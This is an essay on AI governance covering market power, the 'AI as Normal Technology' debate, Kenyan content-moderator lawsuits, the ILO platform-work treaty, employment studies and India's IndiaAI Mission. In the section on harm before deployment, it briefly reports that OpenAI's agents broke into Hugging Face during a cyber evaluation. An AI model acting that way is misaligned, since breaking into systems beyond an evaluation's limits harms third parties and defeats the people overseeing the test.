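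They add that the big cloud companies gain from the data-centre boom even if the AI boom fails, because start-ups have to pay for computing power before they make any profit.

In their view, this market power becomes political power. Companies press governments for tax exemptions and deregulation, and employers and public agencies use AI on people who cannot opt out or contest a mistake. This argument does not depend on the technology working well, because a benefits system that wrongly rejects claims still gives power to whoever runs it.

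Some of the report has dated badly. Brennan and colleagues called AI a bubble and wrote that it lacked a consistent revenue stream. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. There could still be a bubble, since revenue is not profit, but customers are clearly paying. That makes the market-power argument more pressing, because control of an industry is worth more when the industry is successful.

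Open-weight models are a better objection. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan put these models only months behind the most capable closed ones. If that is right, a company or government can avoid depending on OpenAI or Google for the model. But it still needs chips and a data centre to run it, so open-weight models weaken the argument about compute less than the argument about models.

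### What they would have governments do

Both pairs of remedies reflect a dislike of concentrated power. In one of his slides, Narayanan tells policymakers to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence", a message that could easily have come from the AI Now Institute. The remedies differ on whether governments should help AI spread.

Narayanan wants them to. He recommends spending on the things that become more valuable as automation increases, such as AI literacy, workforce training, open data and energy infrastructure. Brennan and colleagues want to reject the current course of large-scale AI and support innovation "without AI at the center". Their programme includes:

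- breaking up large companies and enforcing antitrust law;
- organising workers, both to influence how employers use AI and to reduce the industry's power overall;
- strict rules against the most harmful uses, and regulation of every stage from development to deployment;
- public investment in technology that does not depend on large private companies.

Suppose a public hospital has money for an AI system that decides which patients to see first. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach suggests digitising its records, training the nurses and having the health regulator check the results. Brennan and colleagues would first ask whether the nurses had agreed to it, which company would hold the data, and whether the hospital would do better to hire more nurses. A good administrator might ask all of these questions, but could not afford to act on every answer with a fixed budget.

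The two approaches also assign responsibility differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want regulators to focus on how people use AI in each sector, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. Brennan and colleagues think it is naive to trust developers and object to the industry "grading its own homework".

Supporters of the frontier-risk framing could share that last complaint, because they also want outsiders to test models. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that people with opposing views of AI can agree on. So people can support independent auditing without first deciding whether the main danger is monopoly or catastrophe, though the auditors would still need to know which of the two to look for.

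### Is adoption slow?

Advocates of the frontier-risk framing reply that AI is improving too fast for historical comparisons to apply. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months, which would still mean an eightfold increase in a year.

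In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They added that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Most of the evidence that critics raise therefore does not count against their argument. Rapid adoption would, and the original essay names the adoption rate of new applications as a key metric to watch.

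In the US Census Bureau's regular surveys, about 18% of American firms said they used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). That is a rise of half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031, although new technologies often spread faster after a slow start.

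If the length of task that AI could handle doubled every four months, it would have quadrupled over the same eight months. Adoption clearly lags capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But a firm that drafts the occasional email with a chatbot counts the same in the Census figure as one that has rebuilt its business around AI, so the figure could miss deep changes in a minority of firms.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. One would expect use to grow without profit becoming more widespread if organisations had not yet adapted.

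The share might also have stayed at 37% because companies that already reported an effect are now reporting a much bigger one. Or competition might be forcing firms to pass their savings on to customers, in which case AI would be benefiting the economy without raising profits. A survey of managers' own estimates cannot show which explanation is right.

Software is a harder test for the slow-diffusion argument, because programmers took up AI early and can distribute their work instantly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). At 180%, programmers did about twice as much coding per release as before.

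Perhaps the bottleneck has moved to reviewing code, testing it and deciding what is worth building. That would fit what the AI as Normal Technology guide says about jobs, which is that the parts AI takes over are often not the bottlenecks. However, release counts are a poor measure of quality, and download counts leave out software that companies write for their own use.

Together these results support slow diffusion reasonably well, at least for businesses. A jump in adoption to 60%, with a matching rise in profits, would have seriously weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but nothing like that happened. Some groups of workers can still be greatly affected even if the averages barely change.

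### Harm that does not wait for adoption

None of these figures measures the risk of catastrophe. If one person uses AI to attack a power grid, the attack works just as well whether 2% or 22% of firms have adopted AI. The journalist Derek Thompson called the normal-technology essay "one of the best and wisest pieces of writing" he had seen about AI, and he accepts its account of the labour market. But he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal because new abilities can emerge that even the developers did not know about. He also thinks these dangers justify extraordinary government action.

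Kapoor and Narayanan replied to him in May 2026 and conceded the central point, that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. They said their argument about misuse had always been a separate one, which depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society prepares.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software for finding security flaws. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, have outperformed human experts for years, and anyone can download one. They became mainly defensive tools because defenders had the same software and better access to the systems under test. On biological weapons, they point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials whether or not AI played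 a part.

They accept that the transition could be rough. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies have weak defences, and someone will have to pay to improve them. They also admit that the US government has done little of this work and is not good at it. This is a serious weakness in their recommendation, which relies on governments doing the work well.

Restricting access to dangerous capabilities has weaknesses too. Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how much it restricts people in anticipation of harm, burdens companies that do not directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By that measure, American export controls on chips are modest, while a licence for every capable model would be extreme. They argue that rivals can match frontier models within months, so governments that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would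 have to keep tightening the rules.

A delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for voluntary testing before release, so the practical disagreement is partly about how much a short delay is worth. It is worth least to a hospital that could not afford the repairs. Such a hospital would probably be in a poor country, and funding its resilience would count as both development and protection against catastrophe.

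The 2025 guide's claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, has also become harder to defend. Harm can evidently start before a product reaches a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, as METR described the next month in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

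The remaining objection is the fear, which Thompson describes, that AI systems able to write their own code will start a cycle of recursive self-improvement leading to superintelligence. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems, and that the field was "nowhere close" to such a cycle. In a footnote, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if the cycle began.

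In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people supervised the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents more independently on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. So AI already does much of the labour of AI research, but its judgement about what counts as a good result looks much weaker.

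Kapoor and Narayanan's own view has shifted slightly. In a May 2026 post in *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither it nor the code. They nevertheless accept that the experiment adds to growing evidence that agents can work almost unaided for very long periods on some kinds of task.

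In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that charitable giving is a poor test because people often do it willingly. That objection is fair, but the result still makes their prediction less secure.

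*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people, including the reply's author, would like it to be true. That may be so, but a view people hope is true can also be well supported. The essay's view of the economy has held up, but its view of catastrophe relies on a forecast about attackers, defenders and machine researchers that company surveys cannot check.

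### Growth without catching up

Even a large economic benefit from AI might leave poor countries as far behind as before, because growth alone does not guarantee convergence, in which incomes rise proportionally faster in poorer countries than in richer ones.

In an invented example, average income is $60,000 in a rich country and $3,000 in a poor one, a ratio of 20 to 1. AI raises output by 10% in both. The rich country gains $6,000 a person and the poor one $300, but the poor country pays $100 of that to foreign companies for models and cloud computing.

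| | Rich country | Poor country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | $3,000 | 20.0 |
| After AI, with no payments abroad | $66,000 | $3,300 | 20.0 |
| After AI, with $100 paid abroad | $66,000 | $3,200 | 20.6 |

People in the poor country are nearly 7% better off, which matters a great deal at that income, but they have also fallen further behind the rich country. The table leaves out the fees that the rich country receives, which would widen the gap if its companies own the models and chips.

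Assuming an equal 10% gain is also generous, because access to AI isn't enough to use it productively. Many poor countries lack the training, digital records, open data and energy on Narayanan's list of investments. A clinic cannot do much with a diagnostic model if the power fails every afternoon and the patient records are on paper. Someone must also check the output and answer for mistakes, which requires trained staff and a working regulator. If electrification is a guide, countries with these things will benefit decades before countries without them.

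AI could instead help poor countries catch up if its advantages for them are large enough. A nurse in a village with no doctor may gain more from a medical chatbot than a specialist in Boston who already has colleagues to ask. New AI products also reach the whole world almost at once, whereas personal computers were too expensive for most people for years. Free open-weight models could reduce poor countries' payments abroad. The Census figures cover only American firms, so they don't show whether poor countries are catching up.

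The two publications help less with this than their concern for inequality might suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor draw most of their evidence from the United States. Brennan and colleagues write mainly for American policymakers and movement leaders, and almost all the organisations they list as contributors are American or European. Breaking up Google would spread its profits among more owners, most of whom would probably still live in rich countries.

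Competition might lower prices, though. If the poor country's payments fell from $100 to $50 a person, its average income would rise to $3,250 and the ratio would fall to 20.3, which is still higher than before AI. To bring the ratio below 20, the poor country would have to gain more than 10% after paying for AI. That would require either using AI better at home or owning a share of it.

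## Labour: the people who label data and the people whose jobs change

Kenya already earns money from the AI industry through workers in Nairobi, who label training data and review posts that social media platforms may have to remove. Other workers are affected when their employer adopts a model that can do part of their job. The labour framing covers both groups, but their concerns differ. Data labellers mainly want better terms for the work AI creates, while workers such as call-centre agents may fear losing their jobs.

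### What data workers do

Data workers clean, label and check the data that models learn from, according to Fairwork (2025), an Oxford University project that assessed conditions at the outsourcing company Sama. A worker might draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs to help train a car to recognise them, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Content moderators decide whether a flagged post breaks a platform's rules, and companies can use those decisions to train software that finds similar posts.

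In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers at Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. OpenAI wanted the labels for a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT, so these workers, who were among the worst-paid in the industry, were in effect doing AI safety work.

Facebook's moderators watched videos of child abuse and killings for hours on end and say they had too little access to counsellors, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). One of them, called Wabe in Hellerstein's *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023), had taught science to university students before he joined Sama, and within weeks of joining he was seeing his friends' faces in the shadows.

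Reported pay varies. Perrigo (2022), in *Meta Accused Of Human Trafficking and Union-Busting in Kenya*, gave $1.50 an hour as the lowest figure, while CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages* says about 260 Facebook moderators earned $2.20 an hour. Perrigo's 2023 article put take-home pay on the OpenAI project at about $1.32 to $2 an hour, under a contract that paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs.

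Sama's defence is that it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support. The moderators dispute the claim about support. The claim about wages could well be true, because Kenya's minimum wage is very low. But someone with few other offers may reasonably accept $2 an hour from a client that could easily afford more, so comparing the pay with local wages cannot show whether it is fair.

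The most striking evidence of harm comes from the lawsuits. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a Nairobi psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in 144 of the moderators who were suing. Nobody examined a comparison group, and people who sue are probably in worse health than those who don't. But if Sama employed about 260 moderators, 144 is more than half of them, even if everyone the psychiatrist did not see was well. (Staff turnover would lower that share.)

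### Whose workers are they?

Meta hired Sama to review Facebook posts, and Sama recruited and paid the moderators. The moderators argue that Meta should share responsibility because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Meta replied that it had no activities in Kenya and was not their direct employer, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. If that defence succeeded, the moderators could claim only from Sama, which has far less money.

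The chain can be longer than this. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io mapped work done in 39 African countries. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the work passed through subcontractors mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe before reaching clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. A worker in such a chain may not know which company to complain about.

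A client can also end its contract. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta ended a large contract. Sama had already stopped doing content moderation and was labelling AI data for Meta. In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns over Meta’s evasion*, the labour-rights group Equidem accuses Meta of cutting ties to escape accountability. Meta may have had ordinary commercial reasons, but the layoffs are a warning to unions at contractors that they can win better terms from an employer like Sama and still lose the work to another country.

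### Four years in court

Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleges that Sama sacked him for trying to form a union. He also claims that job advertisements hid what the work involved, and that this amounted to forced labour. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

About 185 other moderators brought a second case in March 2023, after Sama dismissed them. They say that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, refused to hire them. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, they also allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed Africa's first content moderators' union.

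The workers' main victory so far is a September 2024 ruling by the Court of Appeal that Meta could face trial in Kenya. The ruling matters to every foreign company that hires through a Kenyan contractor. The same court refused to order anyone to pay the moderators' salaries while the case continued, and settlement talks had collapsed the year before.

Progress since then has been slow. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that a judge postponed rulings that both groups had expected in February 2026. In April the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. allAfrica's headline said that the court backed the moderators, but the order was only procedural. The larger case returned to court on 19 October, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) notes that the claims remain unproven.

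Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty more former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings. In November the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi (2026), *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

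### The bill that Sama asked for

Kenya's government has meanwhile tried to change the law. Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) reports that a bill with new rules on who is responsible for outsourced workers appeared less than two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling. In December 2024 President William Ruto said that Sama had come to him about its legal troubles. He announced "we have changed the law", although Parliament had not yet passed any such change, and promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter".

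TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* quotes a clause that is odd in light of that promise. It makes the outsourcing firm responsible for any claim under a worker's contract, and stops the firm from arguing that somebody else benefited from the work. That wording would make it easier for workers to sue Sama, but the client stands to gain, because its lawyers could argue that Parliament has put the responsibility on the outsourcing firm.

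In The Standard's *Cotu wants Senate to recall Bill on multinationals*, the head of Cotu, Kenya's national union federation, objects that the bill shields multinationals while putting liability on local firms and workers. Business groups wanted responsibility to stay largely with the outsourcing company. According to Kenyans.co.ke, the bill's sponsor, Aaron Cheruiyot, described it as a collection of changes that industry had requested to make Kenya more attractive to investors.

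Workers might like another part of the bill. In July 2026, allAfrica reported that the majority leader in the National Assembly had told members the bill would extend the legal definition of an employee to people who work remotely for outsourcing firms. Someone who labels data at home could then claim an employee's rights, though still only from the outsourcing firm.

Tech workers asked the High Court to stop the bill, but in June 2026 the court declined to intervene. The National Assembly passed the amendments on 19 August, and as of 25 September they were awaiting President Ruto's assent. The conflict between development and labour is unusually clear here, because the government is willing to limit whom workers can sue in order to gain outsourcing jobs.

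### A treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference, the annual assembly of the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding international standard for platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it. According to Bot Populi, fourteen governments abstained, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom.

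The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) does not mention data labelling or content moderation. Human Rights Watch says that it applies to both, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the work it covers. The convention covers any "digital labour platform", meaning an entity that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request, online or in person.

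A website that uses an algorithm to assign labelling tasks to freelancers clearly fits this definition. Sama's office in Nairobi fits only if software makes enough of the decisions about who does what. Meta runs a social network, which is not obviously a labour platform.

If a country allows intermediaries between a platform and its workers, the treaty requires the government to divide responsibilities between the platform and the intermediaries. The Nairobi moderators want this, but it helps them only if a court or a national law treats a company in the subcontracting chain as a labour platform. A government may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting employers and unions.

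For workers it does cover, the treaty requires platforms to explain before hiring how automated systems will monitor them or make decisions about them. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that hurt them, and for a review if the platform withholds pay, suspends an account or dismisses them. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review.

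The ILO's standard for platform work is weaker on pay. It guarantees a minimum wage only to platform workers in an employment relationship and asks governments to consider extending it to the rest, although the National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) says that the minimum wage applies whatever a worker's formal status. Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* points out that the standard also doesn't presume that platform workers are employees. A freelance labeller could therefore have a right to an explanation of how she lost her account but no right to a minimum wage.

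The treaty comes into force twelve months after two countries have ratified it, and only for countries that ratify. It cannot bind any country before June 2027.

### Three findings that seem to disagree

Most of the evidence about jobs that AI changes is about office workers, and much of it is American. It doesn't all measure the same thing, though people quote it as if it did.

The ILO's index of occupational exposure estimates how much of each occupation's work AI could do. For *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far AI could automate particular tasks. They had experts review the scores, then used an AI model to extend them to nearly 30,000 tasks. About a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed group. The share with some exposure is 34% in high-income countries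 and 11% in low-income ones. Exposed workers might lose their jobs or keep them and finish their work sooner.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the American payroll company ADP to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement.

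A gap of 19% compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in less exposed ones, so it does not mean that employers fired 19% of these workers. If employment rose by 10% in less exposed jobs and fell by 11% in exposed ones, the gap would be 19%. Employers can also create a gap without firing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) found that junior employment in American firms that had adopted AI fell relative to other firms, mainly because the adopters hired more slowly.

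In September 2026 Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. This can be consistent with the payroll study, because an unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. Suppose 1,000 people graduate and 100 of them would normally start in highly exposed jobs. With a 19% shortfall, 19 of them don't get those jobs. If 15 of the 19 find other work, the other four are unemployed, and the graduate unemployment rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, which a survey could easily miss.

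These findings can all be true. AI could affect a quarter of the world's jobs, has perhaps made it harder for young Americans to start in a few occupations, and has not produced a visible surge in graduate unemployment. The 15 graduates who found other work may still be worse off, for example if their new jobs don't require a degree. Only about a fifth of American firms report any use of AI, so much larger effects would be surprising at this stage.

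In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. No effect measured so far comes close to that, but his forecast extends to 2030. The payroll gap is consistent with either the early stage of such a decline or a modest change that is nearly complete.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

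The jobs that AI can do most easily are done on a screen, so people can also do them from home. Employers may have cut back on beginners because training someone over video calls is difficult. Or they may have learned to manage people remotely and hired experienced programmers abroad. Both changes began around the same time as ChatGPT, so a chart of young workers' employment would look much the same whether remote work or AI caused the decline.

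In the original study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether remote work explained the pattern by leaving out occupations suited to it, and the pattern remained. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of the gap in some occupations, such as programming.

Evidence from abroad could help show whether young Americans are losing junior jobs to offshoring or to AI. If American firms are sending the work overseas, India and the Philippines should gain jobs as young Americans lose them, but if AI is doing the work, those countries should eventually lose jobs too. The usage data that AI companies pledged at New Delhi to share could also help.

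### When the wage difference stops mattering

India and the Philippines are unusually exposed to AI automation because they sell office work to richer countries. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, according to its trade association, and India's technology industry employs several million. Clients buy from them largely because wages are lower, and would lose that main reason if a program could do the work for less.

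This can happen even if AI does only part of the work. In an invented example, an American firm needs 100 hours of customer support a week. Staff cost $20 an hour in the US and $5 in Manila, but managing a contract abroad adds a fixed $300 a week. AI then takes over 80 of those hours, at the same price wherever the firm's staff are.

| Weekly cost of staff | At home | In Manila, with the contract |
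|---|---|---|
| Before AI (100 hours) | $2,000 | $800 |
| After AI (20 hours) | $400 | $400 |

AI takes over 80 hours of work in Manila, and the remaining 20 could move to the United States even though Manila's workers are as cheap as ever. The firm might want that remaining work done nearby anyway, since it would involve the hardest cases.

This is a forecast, and the best measurement from the Philippines is more encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at one software company, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15% on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. But the assistant only suggested replies, while newer systems can handle a whole conversation. The study measured productivity, so it doesn't show how many agents the company would later need.

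Cheaper service might also lead firms to buy more of it, and a Filipino company could sell AI combined with human checking. India has more to fall back on than the Philippines because of its large domestic market. Still, a laid-off agent in Manila is unlikely to have the unemployment insurance a German clerk would, and an American law on notice or dismissal would not help her.

### What workers are asking for

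Because of these problems, unions want to bargain over how an employer introduces AI before it does so. They also want notice when software monitors or assesses people, and human review of decisions that cut someone's pay or end their job. For people whose work disappears, they want income support, usually with retraining.

California adopted part of this in September 2026, when it limited employers' freedom to fire people solely on an AI's decision. If the software wrongly recommends firing a worker, perhaps because it recorded sick leave as idleness, a person may now notice the mistake. That depends on how carefully the manager reviews each case, and one who approves 200 recommended dismissals in an hour has an average of 18 seconds for each.

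The limit on dismissals also does little about the gap in the payroll data if that gap comes from slower hiring, because it doesn't protect graduates who were never hired. Income support would reach them, and bargaining over how many trainees a firm takes on might too.

Employers object to the cost and breadth of such rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection in October 2025, when he vetoed an earlier bill because its notice requirements covered even innocuous tools. If a firm must send a notice every time it uses a spreadsheet to help set a rota, nobody will read the notices. That is a good reason to keep the law narrow, but it is a rather weak argument against requiring a person to check a dismissal.

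Employers also worry about losing control over who counts as an employee. According to OnLabor, they opposed the ILO's decision to negotiate any standard on platform work. Nation Thailand's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* reports that after delegates adopted the standard, the International Organisation of Employers praised it for letting each country determine employment status under its own laws. That flexibility could also leave a freelance labeller without a minimum wage.

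In poorer countries, the main objection to labour rules is that work will move elsewhere. The layoffs at Sama make this hard to dismiss. An international standard partly answers the objection, because a client gains less by leaving Kenya if the next country has the same rules, but many countries would have to ratify it.

### A seat for unions

The ILO is the only multilateral body that gives workers' and employers' representatives a formal role in making international law, as Bot Populi notes. Each member country sends two delegates for its government, one for employers and one for workers, and each votes independently. The OECD formally consults unions through its Trade Union Advisory Committee, which has no vote. Unions had no place on the second day of the Bletchley Park summit.

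Even at the ILO, a country's worker delegate normally comes from its largest union organisations, so a moderators' union with a few hundred members has to persuade those organisations to take up its cause. That has gone fairly well in Kenya, since Cotu opposes the outsourcing bill, but it might not in a country where the federation mostly represents teachers and civil servants.

Someone who puts catastrophic risk first can support everything on the unions' list and still think it leaves the most severe harms unaddressed. They would be right, since requiring notice before dismissal does not stop anyone from using a model to design a pathogen. That is a fair reply to anyone who offers labour law as a complete programme for AI governance. It has less force against a labour ministry, which has inspectors who can check payslips but no one who could evaluate a frontier model.

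The two concerns overlap in data labelling. The people who labelled violent text for OpenAI were helping to make ChatGPT safer. A developer that relies on human judgement to teach a model what to refuse has a practical reason to want labellers who are rested, well paid and free to report problems.

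## Public infrastructure: state-funded computing, models and data

Even if data workers had better pay and conditions, the same companies would still own the models and data centres. Supporters of the public-infrastructure framing want governments to supply some of these models and data centres, or at least decide who can use them and at what price. India is a good test because it is well known for building public digital systems, and its national AI programme has run long enough to produce some results.

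### From identity and payments to AI

Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems, such as identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and companies build services. India did much to popularise the term. In 2010 its government began issuing Aadhaar numbers, which have 12 digits and are linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. It has since issued more than 1.3 billion. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, lets customers of different banks pay each other instantly, whichever apps they use. By August 2025 people were making about 20 billion UPI payments a month.

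These systems reinforce each other. Aadhaar made it cheap for banks to verify new customers' identities, which helped more people open accounts, and UPI let them use those accounts for payments. Private companies run the most popular payment apps but don't own the network, so a new company can offer payments without building its own. When India chaired the G20 in 2023, the group welcomed a framework for digital public infrastructure, and other governments began to treat the Indian systems as a model.

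*From Divide to Delivery*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as infrastructure and argues that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund should give it the priority that ports and roads once had. It cites Aadhaar and UPI, India's digital identity and payment systems, as proof that public digital goods can include people on a large scale. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) praises India for using its existing systems to deliver AI services in 22 languages without trying to make every component itself.

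The comparison with UPI is limited because a payment network can handle one more payment at almost no cost and becomes more useful as more people join, and neither is true of computing power.

### Copying a model and sharing a chip

Suppose a government spends $25 million training a model to transcribe speech in a dozen languages. The trained model is a file that any number of clinics can download without depriving one another. If a company owned the model and charged each clinic $1,000, a clinic with only $300 to spend would go without, even though giving it a copy would cost almost nothing. The company has to charge something to recover its $25 million, so it may never train a model for languages whose speakers have little money.

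This is the standard argument for public funding, and it applies to datasets as well as models. It doesn't extend to running the model, because each clinic still needs a computer that can do it.

Two users can't share the same hour of chip time, so somebody has to choose between, say, a university and a start-up by price, queue or committee. Private companies already sell chip time, so a government needs a further reason to supply it. Research may benefit people who didn't pay for it, or a promising start-up may be unable to borrow. The government may also worry that the few foreign companies that dominate the market will raise prices or cut off its supply.

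Unused chip time also can't be saved for later. If a chip is idle, letting one more person use it costs little beyond the electricity, so strict rules about who qualifies make little sense.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues from a similar starting point that India should spend more on data and less on compute. Sahdev's reasons are that competition is already making any given level of AI capability cheaper to reach, that chips are nearly worthless after about eight years, and that India's advantage is its languages, which nobody else has a strong reason to record. The economics seem mostly right to me, but a team that needs to train a model this year can't wait for next year's cheaper chips.

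### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, or about $1.1 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates. Less than half of that is for compute, according to the breakdown in Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. S&P Global, however, describes the whole sum as money for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

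| Part of the mission | Billion rupees over five years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 45.6 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 19.7 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 19.4 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 8.8 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 6.9 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 2.0 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 1.0 | 1.0% |

This budget gives compute more than twice as much as models, and datasets very little. If the case for public supply is strongest for things people can copy, models and datasets should get more than compute.

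The government relies on private companies, including Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta, for most of the chips. They bid to supply chip time, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets its price. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies then apply to use it. In a March reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, the government put the average price at 115 rupees per GPU hour and promised to pay up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. With the full subsidy, a user would pay 69 rupees, close to the 65 rupees (about $0.68) that the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, gives as the subsidised rate.

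Teams that train large models pay more. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the lowest bid for Nvidia's H100, a chip that developers often use for training, at around 140 rupees an hour. A 40% subsidy reduces that to 84 rupees.

The number of chips has grown well beyond the original target of 10,000, reaching 38,231 by March 2026 and passing 45,000 by June. That was still short of the 58,000 implied by the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who said in February that India would add 20,000 to its 38,000 within a week, according to Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026).

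### Who uses it, and what they have made

By March 2026 the mission had approved 190 projects, including 78 from government bodies and 46 from start-ups and small firms, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). By July, 237 projects had approval for a total of 9.3 million GPU hours, according to Vaishnaw's reply to parliament, reported in ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

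45,000 chips could supply that much computing in less than nine days. The supposed national total probably leaves out the companies building large models. One of them, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, which comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, or nearly twice that total.

Vaishnaw also listed 20 proposals for Indian models that the government had chosen to support, including Sarvam's models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The mission had produced 62 prototypes and put 20 AI applications into use. It had awarded 686 fellowships, about 5% of its target of roughly 13,500.

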